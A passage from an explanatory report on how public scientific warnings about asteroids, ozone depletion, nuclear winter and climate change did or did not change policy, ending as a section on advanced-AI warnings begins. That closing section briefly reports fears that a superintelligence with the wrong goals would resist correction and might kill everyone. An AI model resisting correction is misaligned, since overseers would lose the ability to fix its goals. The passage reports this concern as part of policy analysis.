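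The telescope also accounts for most of the current planetary defense budget. In NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), the White House proposed cutting planetary science by nearly a third from its 2024 level but slightly increasing planetary defense to $304.2 million, including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor. Congress raised the telescope's funding to $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, reported that a House committee proposed $283.7 million for fiscal 2027 to keep the launch on schedule.

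The 2026 budget request projects that planetary defense spending will fall to $81 million in 2028, once the NEO Surveyor telescope is in space. Excluding NEO Surveyor, NASA spent about $41 million on planetary defense in 2024, almost the same as in 2014 and considerably less after adjusting for inflation.

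## Were asteroid researchers scaremongering?

Most asteroid researchers did not exaggerate the danger. They admitted that a catastrophic impact was very unlikely in anyone's lifetime, and their estimate of the risk was reasonable for its time. But some of their announcements were careless, and a few weapons scientists overstated the threat from small objects while promoting technology to shoot them down.

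### The "giggle factor"

In the early 1990s people tended to laugh at warnings about asteroids, which researchers called the "giggle factor". When Vice President Dan Quayle raised the danger in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists and comedians made fun of him. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, partly blames the ridicule for NASA's reluctance to get involved. NASA printed very few copies of its reports on finding and deflecting asteroids when it sent them to Congress in 1993, and it issued no press release.

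Some scientists were wary too. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions at first rejected a paper by Clark Chapman and David Morrison on the present-day danger, partly because they feared it would distract from the dinosaurs. The journal *Science* later rejected the pair's article without sending it out for review, and *Nature* published it in 1994.

Careless publicity made the subject easier to mock. After an asteroid passed close to Earth in March 1989, a NASA press release suggested that it would have hit if it had arrived six hours earlier. But its orbit did not quite cross Earth's, so it would have missed whenever it arrived. That December, a Chinese news agency mistranslated an American story about asteroids, and the national television news announced that one was about to strike China.

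### How a tiny chance becomes 1 in 20,000

Chapman and Morrison responded to the jokes by estimating the risk. A table in their *Nature* article put an American's chance of dying in an impact at 1 in 20,000. Chapman showed Congress the same table in 1998, in testimony attached to Cherry's memo on the hearing.

| Cause of death | Lifetime chance (United States) |
|---|---|
| Road accident | 1 in 100 |
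| Fire | 1 in 800 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 20,000 |
| Plane crash | 1 in 20,000 |
| Flooding | 1 in 30,000 |
| Tornado | 1 in 60,000 |

Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, set out the reasoning. Craters on the Moon show how often objects of each size arrive. An impact of about 500,000 megatons, from an asteroid somewhat under two kilometres wide, should happen about once in 500,000 years. They assumed that it would ruin harvests around the world and kill 1.5 billion people, about 27 per cent of the population at the time. For someone who lives 70 years, this gives:

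yearly chance × share of people killed × years of life = 1/500,000 × 0.27 × 70 ≈ 1/26,000

Adding deaths from the huge waves that smaller ocean impacts would cause brings the figure to about 1 in 20,000.

The result seems too high because most people think about how often a disaster happens and forget how many people it would kill. The chance of such an impact during a 70-year life is about 1 in 7,000, but it would kill more than a quarter of everyone alive, wherever they lived. Tornadoes strike every year but hit very few people.

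The estimate was also very uncertain, as Morrison and colleagues said. Nobody knew how much energy an impact would need to ruin harvests worldwide, and the plausible values spanned a factor of a hundred. Smaller asteroids are much more common, so the odds could have been anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. The table left out that range, so a rough calculation looked as reliable as odds based on counts of plane crashes.

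Averages can also mislead people about what to expect. A toll of 1.5 billion every 500,000 years averages 3,000 deaths a year, but in nearly all of those years nobody would die from an impact. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, calculated the same average and noted that tobacco was killing about 3 million people a year. They accepted that a threat to civilisation might deserve special treatment, but argued that governments should then also look systematically at other such threats, including new pandemics.

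But the researchers were asking for little money. The search that Morrison's group designed would have cost about $10 million a year. If it had prevented only a tenth of the average annual death toll, each death avoided would have cost about $33,000. Morrison compared the search to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. Chapman's statements also suggest that he was not scaremongering. He told Congress that "we can still sleep well at night" and wrote that many other hazards, mostly medical or related to war, deserved more urgent attention.

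Surveys have since lowered the odds a good deal. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of the large asteroids, and none of those poses a danger in the next century, so only about a twentieth of the risk from large asteroids remains. The surveys do little to reduce the risk from comets that arrive from far beyond the planets with only months of warning. The formula's 1 in 26,000 becomes about 1 in 90,000 if comets made up a quarter of the original risk, as Sagan and Ostro thought possible, and closer to 1 in 500,000 if they made up almost none of it.

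The original estimate was probably also somewhat high, because there are fewer than half as many large asteroids as astronomers believed in the mid-1990s. But most of the fall comes from learning that the asteroids on the list will not hit us this century, which nobody could have known in 1994.

### Weapons in search of an enemy

The charge of self-interest was most serious when it concerned nuclear weapons. In early 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, NASA held its workshop on deflecting asteroids at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Edward Teller, who had attacked the nuclear winter theory in the 1980s, attended with Lowell Wood, who also championed missile defence. Teller wanted to practise by moving an asteroid with a nuclear bomb.

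Before the meeting, many of the weapons researchers had received an analysis by Wood and colleagues claiming that very small asteroids, which hit Earth often, posed a great danger. Several came with plans to adapt anti-missile technology. Chapman and Morrison told them that asteroids this small burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere, and that the serious danger came from objects wider than about 1.5 kilometres. The charge of exaggeration is justified here. The mistake made the threat look frequent and like the kind of target missile defences were designed to hit.

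The organisers kept reporters out, which made the press more suspicious. The physicist Robert Park criticised the meeting in *The New York Times*, and a headline in *The Wall Street Journal* read "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"

The sociologist Felicity Mellor (2007) later extended the criticism to the astronomers, arguing in *Colliding Worlds* that asteroid research had helped to make weapons in space seem legitimate. Astronomers had described asteroids as enemies and told stories in which technology saves the world, and such stories tend to end with the use of a weapon. The astronomers had also kept meeting weapons scientists despite their own doubts about putting weapons in space.

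They did keep meeting. Morrison wrote a book chapter with Teller, and the Air Force paid for the equipment that found most of the large asteroids. But the astronomers had worried about the weapons from the start. After NASA's first workshop on the subject in 1981, while the members were drafting their report, George Wetherill warned that talk of nuclear explosions in space could make the Cold War more dangerous. After the Los Alamos workshop, Chapman refused to be listed as an author of its report and published a critique in an appendix to the proceedings. He supported a better search for asteroids but did not support keeping missiles ready on the launch pad.

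Astronomers could benefit from public fear of asteroids, since it might help fund their telescopes. Chapman acknowledged this and noted that some observers defended a later false alarm partly because the publicity might bring them money. The same interest could explain astronomers' opposition to the weapons plans, which would have competed with telescopes for funding. But whatever their motives, they were right that small asteroids burn up.

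Mellor's concern about how others would use the research has held up better than any suggestion that the danger was invented. In 1996 Chinese officials objected to a ban on nuclear tests because the bombs might be needed against asteroids. The Center for Public Integrity (2013) found that weapons designers in the United States and Russia cited asteroids as a reason to keep or build very large bombs that had few other uses left. In 2014 Congress's auditors reported that the United States was keeping some surplus warhead parts until officials decided whether the parts might be needed for planetary defense. So the asteroid threat has probably helped preserve a few weapons, although it has not led anyone to put weapons in space.

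### The power to aim an asteroid

Carl Sagan and the radar astronomer Steven Ostro had a different objection, which would apply even if everyone's motives were good. Any technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

A small push can make an asteroid miss Earth if it comes early enough. Changing the asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second shifts it by about 3,000 kilometres over ten years, or roughly 9,000 once the change in its orbit is included. Since Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, this could turn a hit into a miss. A push about ten times as strong could in principle turn a miss of 100,000 kilometres into a hit.

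Sagan and Ostro thought that, of the hundred or so large asteroids then known, about one each century would pass close enough for someone to deflect it into Earth. Their example was 1991 OA, which explosions totalling about 60 megatons could redirect into Earth in 2070. Once astronomers had catalogued all 2,000 large asteroids they then expected to find, someone looking for a suitable one might have to wait only a few years.

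Sagan and Ostro put the natural chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next century at about 1 in 5,000. A deflection system would therefore do more harm than good if the chance that someone would use it to cause a comparable disaster was higher. They thought it probably was, because Hitler and Stalin had ruled major countries. They supported the search for asteroids but wanted to delay building a deflection system until astronomers found something on course to hit. A survey would probably give decades of warning, and by then the technology would be cheaper and safer.

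But aiming an asteroid is harder than they made it sound. A defender can push it in any direction that makes it miss, while an attacker has to hit Earth, a target 13,000 kilometres wide, after a journey of years. Other countries could watch the asteroid and try to push it back. And a government with enough rockets and warheads to divert an asteroid could kill millions of people much sooner by using them on Earth. Sagan and Ostro answered that a ruler who wanted to destroy everyone might not care about these objections. That is possible, but the ruler would have to stay in power, or find willing successors, until the asteroid arrived.

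The case for waiting was stronger, at least for large asteroids, and some of the people being criticised came to accept it. Teller backed away from testing bombs on asteroids any time soon. In 2002 Pete Worden, who had arranged Quayle's speech and was by then an Air Force general, told Congress that "we should wait until threats are discovered" before preparing to destroy them (Cowing 2002, *Asteroid Threat Discussed by U.S. Congress*). NASA's later deflection test used a spacecraft without a bomb.

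Sagan and Ostro also expected a better search to cause public alarm. They thought astronomers would find thousands of asteroids passing closer than the Moon before they found one about to hit Earth, and frightened voters might demand defences against dangers that did not exist. The first big scare came four years later, over an asteroid that was going to pass farther away than the Moon.

### A day of doom in March 1998

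Brian Marsden ran the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations. On 11 March 1998 he announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, would pass about 46,000 kilometres from Earth on 26 October 2028. He said the asteroid was "virtually certain" to come closer than the Moon, and told the press that a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". *The New York Times* put the story on its front page.

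Marsden gave no odds, but other astronomers quickly worked out from the announcement that the chance of a collision was at least 1 in 1,000. That was extraordinary for an object that could threaten civilisation on a known date only thirty years away. Chapman (1999), in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, considers that what Marsden had said fully justified the headlines, and places most of the blame on scientists.

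Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had the correct answer that evening. Astronomers knew the asteroid's path well but not how far along it the asteroid would be on the day. Its possible positions therefore formed a strip more than a thousand times as long as it was wide. The strip passed to one side of Earth, so the asteroid might come fairly close but could not hit. The figure of 1 in 1,000 came from treating the uncertainty as a circle with Earth inside it.

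The next day Eleanor Helin's team found the asteroid in photographs from 1990, and both groups calculated that it would miss by nearly a million kilometres. Marsden withdrew the warning that evening, about a day after issuing it. The *New York Post* told readers to "kiss your asteroid goodbye".

JPL's *Asteroid will miss Earth by comfortable distance in 2028*, released that day, says that Yeomans and Chodas had ruled out a collision before the old photographs greatly improved the estimate of the distance. The two could have done so weeks earlier if they had been funded to check. Many accounts, such as Columbia University's *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* (1998), instead credit the photographs with ending the scare.

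Accounts also differ on why the correction took so long. According to the National Association of Science Writers' *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*, Marsden was busy with television interviews and heard about the new result late, from reporters. Chapman, who telephoned Marsden during the scare, says that two colleagues had asked Marsden the previous evening to circulate the result and that he refused. Marsden (1999) replied that the announcement would not have been necessary if other astronomers had not ignored the asteroid for months.

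Marsden wanted more observations, and there is no evidence of a plan to frighten people. One reporter looked for a link to the makers of the film *Deep Impact* and found none. But Marsden had no need to hurry, since the possible impact was thirty years away, and he had made a similar mistake in 1992, when he estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a comet would hit Earth in 2126. The scare still helped the asteroid researchers' cause, as asteroids became the second most common subject of the public's messages to NASA's chief, after the supposed face on Mars.

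### Rules for the next scare

After the scare, NASA suggested that astronomers give it about 24 hours' notice before announcing a possible impact. Critics called this secrecy. Marsden began releasing observations sooner so others could check the calculations. The International Astronomical Union worked on a voluntary system in which experts would review an alarming prediction before anyone announced it.

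Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa tried the new approach in 1999, after finding that the asteroid 1999 AN10 had about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting Earth several decades later. Milani asked colleagues to check the work and put the paper online without publicity. The moderator of an internet forum found the paper and accused Milani of a cover-up, and newspapers reported the story. Marsden had been embarrassed by announcing too early, but astronomers also found it hard to be discreet without looking secretive.

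That June, at a meeting in Turin, Milani put up a slide about another asteroid, covered it with a sheet, and asked the audience to agree on rules for whether to reveal it. By the end of the week they had drafted rules, and Milani immediately uncovered the slide. The asteroid was a couple of hundred metres wide, and its chance of hitting Earth was less than one in a million, too low to need a review.

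The same meeting endorsed the Torino scale, which Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed to tell the public how seriously to take a prediction. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. Nearly every asteroid scores 0, and 10 means a certain collision that would cause a global catastrophe. But the score will be wrong if the calculated odds are wrong. Binzel had given XF11 a 3.5 on an earlier five-point version because he relied on the mistaken odds.

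The scale did not stop alarming headlines either. In 2003, after a week of observations, astronomers could not rule out that the asteroid 2003 QQ47 would hit Earth in 2014. In *Near Earth, but far out*, Kaplinsky (2003) collected the resulting headlines, including "Armageddon set for March 21, 2014" and "Earth is doomed". Two years later, astronomers reworded the scale so that a score of 1 meant a routine discovery and no cause for public concern.

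### An asteroid with a 1 in 32 chance

The most serious test was 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024, and by late January its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 per cent. That led the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue its first threat notice, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). The asteroid reached 3 on the Torino scale. Only Apophis, in 2004, has rated higher.

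The odds peaked at 3.1 per cent, or 1 in 32, on 18 February 2025. Within a week they had fallen almost to zero.

This is what normally happens when astronomers refine an orbit, though it may have looked like another blunder to people following the news. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a strip that runs across Earth, with every position equally likely. The chance of a hit is then Earth's width, about 12,700 kilometres, divided by the length of the strip. New observations shorten the strip.

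| Length of the strip | Is Earth still inside it? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | Yes | 1.3% |
| 500,000 km | Yes | 2.5% |
| 400,000 km | Yes | 3.2% |
| 200,000 km | No | 0 |

As long as Earth stays inside the strip, the odds of impact keep rising, because Earth takes up a larger share of the strip as it shrinks. Once the strip no longer covers Earth, the odds drop to zero. In practice the drop takes several days, because the asteroid is more likely to pass through the middle of the strip than the ends. For about 31 of every 32 asteroids that reach odds of 1 in 32, the odds should eventually fall to zero.

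Given what astronomers knew, the published odds were therefore correct at each stage, even when they were highest. This is the main difference from 1998, when the strip had never covered Earth and the alarm came from a mistake. By 2025 groups in the United States and Europe were calculating the odds independently and publishing them as they changed.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 attracted a lot of public interest, but only briefly. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all* (2026) ranks it among the biggest space stories of 2025, while EarthSky calls the reaction a "short-lived stir". The giggle factor also persisted. The Spectator column *Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the geekoisie* (April 2025) mocked the "Chicken Little lobby" and predicted another round of wasteful spending on space.

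Lawyers and ethicists have argued, more practically, that the episode showed the need for international agreements that are ready to use (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026, *Enabling planetary defense*). The asteroid would have given the world less than eight years to respond. Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait assumed decades of warning, which is reasonable for the large asteroids they had in mind but not for one this small.

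The new orbit still left about a 4 per cent chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon on the same day in 2032. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but a team realised that the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see it in February 2026. The telescope observed it on 18 and 26 February, and on 5 March NASA ruled out an impact. The asteroid will miss the Moon by about 21,200 kilometres, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026).

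## Why did some warnings lead to action and others not?

Governments mostly acted on these warnings when those who could block action had little to lose from it. Publicity and official scientific study were not enough, since nuclear winter received both. A dramatic event was not necessary either, since American regulators banned CFC spray cans without one.

The table compares the cases as they stood when governments were deciding what to do. Ozone has two rows because the American ban and the international treaty came about in different ways.

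| Case | Visible event | Cost of acting | Substitutes | Opponents | Request | Official assessment | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray-can ban, 1978 | None | Low, and many sprays became cheaper | Already on sale | Chemical and spray companies, but divided | Ban one use of CFCs | 1976 | A federal ban |
| Ozone treaty, 1987 | Ozone hole, cause not yet proven | About $21 billion for the United States, far below the expected benefits | In development | European producers and some American officials | Cut production by set amounts and dates | 1986 | Binding cuts, later a phase-out |
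| Nuclear winter, from 1983 | None | Giving up most nuclear weapons | None that both sides accepted | The White House and military planners | Cut arsenals by more than 90 per cent | 1984, with a very wide range | Hearings, reports and a little research money |
| Asteroid search, 1998 | Comet hitting Jupiter | A few million dollars a year | Not needed | Few, apart from reluctance at NASA | Find 90 per cent of the large objects in ten years | 1992 and 1995 | A funded search |

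All four warnings led to an official assessment, so having one cannot explain why the results differed. The nuclear winter warning stands out for how much governments would have had to give up to act on it and how powerful its opponents were. Researchers have proposed several explanations for policy change, and each of the four below fits one of these cases badly.

### Dramatic events

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect politics. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his strict definition of a focusing event. The event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

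Neither event in the table fits this definition well. The comet hit Jupiter in full public view, but astronomers had predicted it a year ahead, and it threatened no particular place on Earth. The ozone hole had grown over several years, and scientists knew about it before the public did. John Kingdon, the political scientist who coined the term, used it more loosely to include a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience, so both events count under his usage.

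The spray-can ban is the worst fit under either definition, because it came before anyone had measured any damage to the ozone layer.

Even a real disaster may not change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the following year. But school shootings in the United States, which also get enormous attention, seldom lead to new laws, because people on each side use them to promote their own account of the problem. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much effect one will have.

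According to the research reviewed in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), an event is more likely to lead to action if people are already interested in the subject, its causes and harms are clear, and organised groups are ready to use it. Asteroid researchers were one such group in 1994.

### A problem, a solution and a political opening

Kingdon argued that an issue gets onto the government's agenda when officials recognise a problem, experts have a workable solution, and politics allows action, all at the same time. Such moments are short, so it helps to have people who keep promoting the solution until one comes. George Brown and the asteroid researchers fit this description well.

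Kingdon's theory was mainly about how issues get onto the agenda, which is often easier than getting a decision. Later researchers added another stage, in which supporters have to build a coalition for the decision. The asteroid search reached the House's agenda in a week but took another four years to become NASA policy.

The ozone treaty is the hardest case for Kingdon's theory. Signé describes an attempt by Cairney and Zahariadis to turn the theory into specific predictions. On the political side, a proposal should do better if voters associate the issue with the governing party, if it suits the national mood, and if organised opposition is limited. In 1987 the president was a Republican whose administration was wary of regulation. Americans worried more about other environmental problems. European producers and some of the president's own officials were resisting deep cuts. The United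 States still pushed for one of the toughest positions in the talks.

No case could contradict Kingdon's theory if almost anything that comes before a decision can count as a political opening. A defender could say, for example, that the opening was the court deadline or the timetable for negotiations. Critics have similarly asked whether Kingdon meant the theory to be tested or just to describe events.

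It is still useful for describing what the nuclear winter warning lacked. Officials knew about the problem, and the arms talks of the late 1980s gave them a political opening. But the scientists had no solution that the people in charge of nuclear weapons would accept.

### Experts on the inside

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gives most of the credit for the ozone rules to a network of scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries. He calls this network an epistemic community, meaning a group of experts who share an understanding of a problem and want governments to act on it. Its members gathered information, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both write their policies.

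A chart based on Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Rowland, Molina and Joseph Farman as members, along with Robert Watson of NASA and Richard Benedick of the State Department. This mix of scientists and officials explains how research could reach the negotiators so quickly. It also makes the theory slightly circular, because Benedick was the chief American negotiator, and a network that includes the people who made the policy is bound to look influential.

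Nuclear winter fits this explanation worst. Three of the five TTAPS scientists worked for NASA, a weapons laboratory had privately confirmed much of their argument, and Yevgeny Velikhov was advising Gorbachev. Paul Crutzen worked on both ozone depletion and nuclear winter, so scientific standing cannot explain why governments acted only on ozone.

Haas could answer that the nuclear winter scientists disagreed in public about how bad it would be, whereas the ozone scientists produced a joint assessment, and that difference probably mattered. But even a united group would have had trouble changing the war plans, because the Pentagon had its own experts on nuclear weapons, its planners counted only blast damage, and atmospheric scientists had no role in choosing targets.

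### Low cost to those who could refuse

Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States supported the ozone treaty because it expected to gain far more than it would pay. A simple model shows why expecting such a gain makes a treaty easier to reach. Suppose there are n similar countries. Cutting emissions costs each one c, and each country's cut is worth b to every country, including itself.

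- If b is greater than c, a country gains by cutting even if nobody else does.
- If c is greater than b but less than nb, all the countries gain if they all cut, but each would do better still by leaving the work to others. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If c is greater than nb, even a treaty that everyone obeys is not worth the cost.

The American government expected a large gain from controlling CFCs even if it acted alone, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty was still worth having, because other countries' production was growing. The forecast for 2100 was an ozone loss of 50 per cent with no controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the treaty.

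Scott Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, gives more weight to enforcement. He attributes the ozone treaty's success to credible sanctions and well-designed ways of making countries comply. The sanctions restricted trade, which mattered to DuPont because it worried that production would move to countries outside the treaty.

The spray-can ban and the response to nuclear winter also fit the idea that warnings are more likely to lead to action when people have less to give up. Shoppers could stop using CFC hair spray without much trouble. A government that gave up most of its nuclear weapons on its own would see itself as defenceless against an enemy that had kept them.

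Cost explains the asteroid case least well, because the search was cheap and NASA still resisted it for years. The larger search proposed in 1992 would have cost about $700,000 per life saved, even if it had prevented only a tenth of the expected deaths and officials had counted only American lives. American regulators often required safety measures that cost several million dollars per life saved. The low cost removed the best objection to the search without giving anyone at NASA a strong reason to support it.

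*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues against Sunstein that a country's total costs and benefits are a poor guide to what its politicians will do. A policy can benefit the country and still fail if the losers are well organised. This is a good reason to ask who could block a decision and what they would lose from it. DuPont could hope to sell the replacements for CFCs. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that ozone depletion suited a technological solution better than many environmental problems do, which gave companies a central role.

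### What the people who gave the warnings remember

In 2018 researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interviewed people who had publicised global dangers, seven about nuclear winter, seven about bioterrorism and six about climate change. They asked what had helped and what had got in the way, to find lessons for scientists warning about biological catastrophes. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) reports the findings.

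The nuclear winter group thought the political climate had both helped and hurt them. The environmental and disarmament movements had prepared people to listen, and one participant said the idea "was in the air". But the Reagan administration was hostile. One scientist, then a NASA contractor, recalled that a NASA administrator had phoned the night before a conference in 1982 and given instructions not to present the results. Another said the Defense Nuclear Agency had withdrawn a grant because the work supported the theory.

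Participants disagreed about whether it helped to describe the danger as planetary. One remembered the chill among delegates at the United Nations in 1989, when countries far from any likely target learned that a war between the superpowers could harm them too. Another, from medicine, thought the public reacted more strongly to the idea of bombs destroying Boston or New York. For people who already feared nuclear war, the added threat of a ruined climate was "gilding the lily".

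Scientists who called for disarmament risked their reputations. One participant said speaking out on nuclear policy would have been "suicidal" for a junior researcher. Another thought having Carl Sagan as the public face of nuclear winter "automatically made people suspect it".

The participants also disagreed about when to go public. Some thought Sagan had moved too early. Others thought scientists' desire for near-certainty, and their public quarrel over a "nuclear autumn", had delayed action. The second view assumes that the government would have acted if the scientists had sounded more united, but Caspar Weinberger's report to Congress makes that doubtful.

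Bioterrorism is a better example of an event changing policy than any case in the table. Before 2001, campaigners struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff. The day after the 11 September attacks, members of Congress began calling one of the campaigners. Within weeks, letters containing anthrax killed five people and infected 17 others. Congress passed major biodefence laws in 2004 and 2006. One campaigner thought the letters had done more than his own efforts. But the campaigners had spent years developing recommendations and rehearsing attacks with officials, so Congress had plans to draw on. The measures also put little burden on anyone who could have blocked them, because they consisted largely of new public spending on medicines and preparedness.

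The study is useful for showing how the campaigners saw their work, but it is weak evidence about what changed policy. The researchers interviewed only twenty people, and the nuclear winter group was recalling events from 35 years earlier. Most were insiders who had developed or promoted the warnings, and some joined because other participants had recommended them. Sagan was dead, and so was D. A. Henderson, who had led the bioterrorism campaign. The researchers did not set out to interview the officials who had turned the nuclear winter scientists down. They also give the gap between Sagan's magazine article and the scientific paper as two months in one place and three in another, when it was just under eight weeks.

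### Climate change as a check

Climate change is a good test of these explanations because the warnings about it had almost everything campaigners usually ask for. The National Academies published an assessment in 1983. In June 1988, during an unusually hot summer, the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate, and newspaper coverage rose sharply. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which regularly reviews the science for governments, began work that year. Later disasters such as Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy made the danger visible.

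Climate policy moved much more slowly than ozone policy had. Governments signed a convention in 1992 that set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrial countries, but the United States never ratified it.

The visible events were less useful than they may seem. Climate change is gradual, unlike a hurricane, and nobody could say that warming alone had caused a particular storm. DeLeo and colleagues make a similar point about pandemics, which become known gradually as cases accumulate. People also tended to think of global warming as something that would happen later, to someone else. Interest fell again after the summer of 1988.

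Cost explains the difference better. Sunstein cites an influential estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion, with a range from $91 billion to $852 billion depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. The $325 billion figure is about 15 times the estimate for the ozone treaty, although the two are not strictly comparable. Several prominent studies also found that the benefits to the United States would be far smaller than the costs. Other economists thought those studies underestimated the damage from warming, but American policy depended on what officials believed. The Senate, which had voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone in 1987, voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries.

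Europe and the United States also switched positions between ozone and climate. Britain, which exported large amounts of CFCs, resisted strong controls on them, and European officials accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". On climate, the Europeans pressed for cuts and the Americans held back, so it is hard to argue that either side simply cared more about the environment. Some countries that accepted the Kyoto Protocol also promised very little. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at the 1990 level when its economic collapse had already cut them by about 30 per cent.

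Rowlands reached a similar conclusion before the Kyoto Protocol. By the end of 1991, some industrial countries thought they could afford to limit greenhouse gases and others did not. Rowlands also thought that a treaty had to seem fair to rich and poor countries. The ozone treaty gave developing countries extra time to comply, and later money, but countries had not yet agreed on who should pay for climate change.

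Public concern cannot explain why some warnings led to action and others did not. Dialogue Earth argues that Americans in the late 1980s were no more worried about ozone than they later were about climate. It also cites a study of 36 policies in which Congress did what the public wanted only half the time. The comparison between ozone and climate relies on patchy polling, but it suggests that the ozone treaty succeeded without unusual public pressure.

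Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that it played down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. A few manufacturers made CFCs, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels, so Kyoto would have been harder to enforce even if it had cost no more than the ozone treaty. It also lacked the ozone treaty's trade sanctions. Barrett doubted that such sanctions would be credible for a treaty covering the whole economy, and suggested separate agreements for individual gases and industries.

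But cost mattered even within the ozone treaty, where the problem and the institutions were the same. Governments found it much harder to give up methyl bromide, a fumigant that also destroys ozone, because many farmers said they had no equally good replacement. Since Sunstein wrote in 2007, solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper, and countries have installed them much faster than most experts expected.

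### Exaggeration or expense?

All these warnings provoked a backlash, with varying effects. The aerosol industry's campaign was unpleasant for Rowland and Molina but did not stop the ban, partly because some companies were already changing their products. By 1982, forecasts of ozone loss had fallen so far that members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned the sprays had they known this in 1977. The ban stayed because manufacturers had already switched.

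During the ozone treaty talks, ridicule hurt Donald Hodel, who opposed strong controls, more than it hurt the scientists. Jokes about asteroids probably delayed the search for them by a few years. The attacks on nuclear winter were more serious, because they came from people close to the government and gave officials a reason to wait.

The campaign against climate policy was better organised and lasted longer. Schoch-Spana and colleagues cite an analysis of 224 publications by conservative American think tanks between 1990 and 1997. In 159 of them, the think tanks tried to discredit the main arguments about climate change. Fossil fuel companies paid for some of the opposition. They had far more to lose than the makers of hair spray, and they had no replacement product that would obviously make them as much money.

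Exaggeration does not seem to be the main reason warnings fail. Exaggerated warnings preceded action on spray cans, the faster CFC phase-out in 1992, and the asteroid search, which NASA adopted two months after the scare over asteroid 1997 XF11. Cautious official reports on climate change, meanwhile, did not produce quick action.

How much governments had to give up is therefore the better predictor of whether they acted. The nuclear winter forecast was exaggerated, but a more careful one would probably not have persuaded Reagan to scrap most of his nuclear weapons. Scouras and colleagues think that some people doubted the science because they disliked the scientists' policy proposals and found doubting it more convenient than arguing about disarmament.

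Exaggeration still does harm, probably most when the remedy requires a large sacrifice. Officials who can solve a problem easily have little reason to look for mistakes in the warning, but those who would have to give up something important will look carefully. They could find a mistake in Sagan's scenario of a 100-megaton war.

### The limits of a few famous cases

With only four cases, an explanation can fit perfectly by luck. Suppose that each of the six features in the table before the final column were a simple yes or no, settled by tossing a coin. The chance that any one of them would match all four outcomes is 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the six would match is

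1 − (15/16)⁶ ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. Adding climate change as a fifth case reduces this to about 17 per cent, which is still too high for much confidence.

The three features are also connected, because a good substitute makes a remedy cheap and cheap remedies tend to have weak opponents. These cases therefore cannot show how much each feature mattered. The two ozone cases are not independent either, because the spray-can ban changed what American companies wanted from a treaty, and many of the same scientists worked on both.

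The sample is also biased towards famous cases. It tends to leave out problems that officials fixed quietly after reading a technical report, and warnings that nobody listened to, because historians rarely write about those. We therefore cannot tell from these cases how often popular warnings succeed, or whether scientists would usually do better to talk to officials in private. Most of the decisions were also American and came within about thirty years of each other.

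Finally, a remedy's low cost is easier to see afterward. The ozone treaty cost less than the EPA had predicted because companies found better technology. Officials facing a new warning have only the early estimates, and some of those will come from the companies that would have to pay.

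## Have public warnings about advanced AI changed policy?

Public warnings about advanced AI have changed some policy, though much less than the people giving them wanted. Britain set up and funded a safety institute, and California and New York passed laws covering the largest AI companies. Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risks from AI by early December 2026, although three serious proposals were pending.

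The warnings are about what is usually called superintelligence, AI that could outperform people at almost everything. Researchers cannot yet reliably control which goals AI systems pursue. People who give these warnings fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction and might kill everyone.

### From a philosopher's book to a viral resignation

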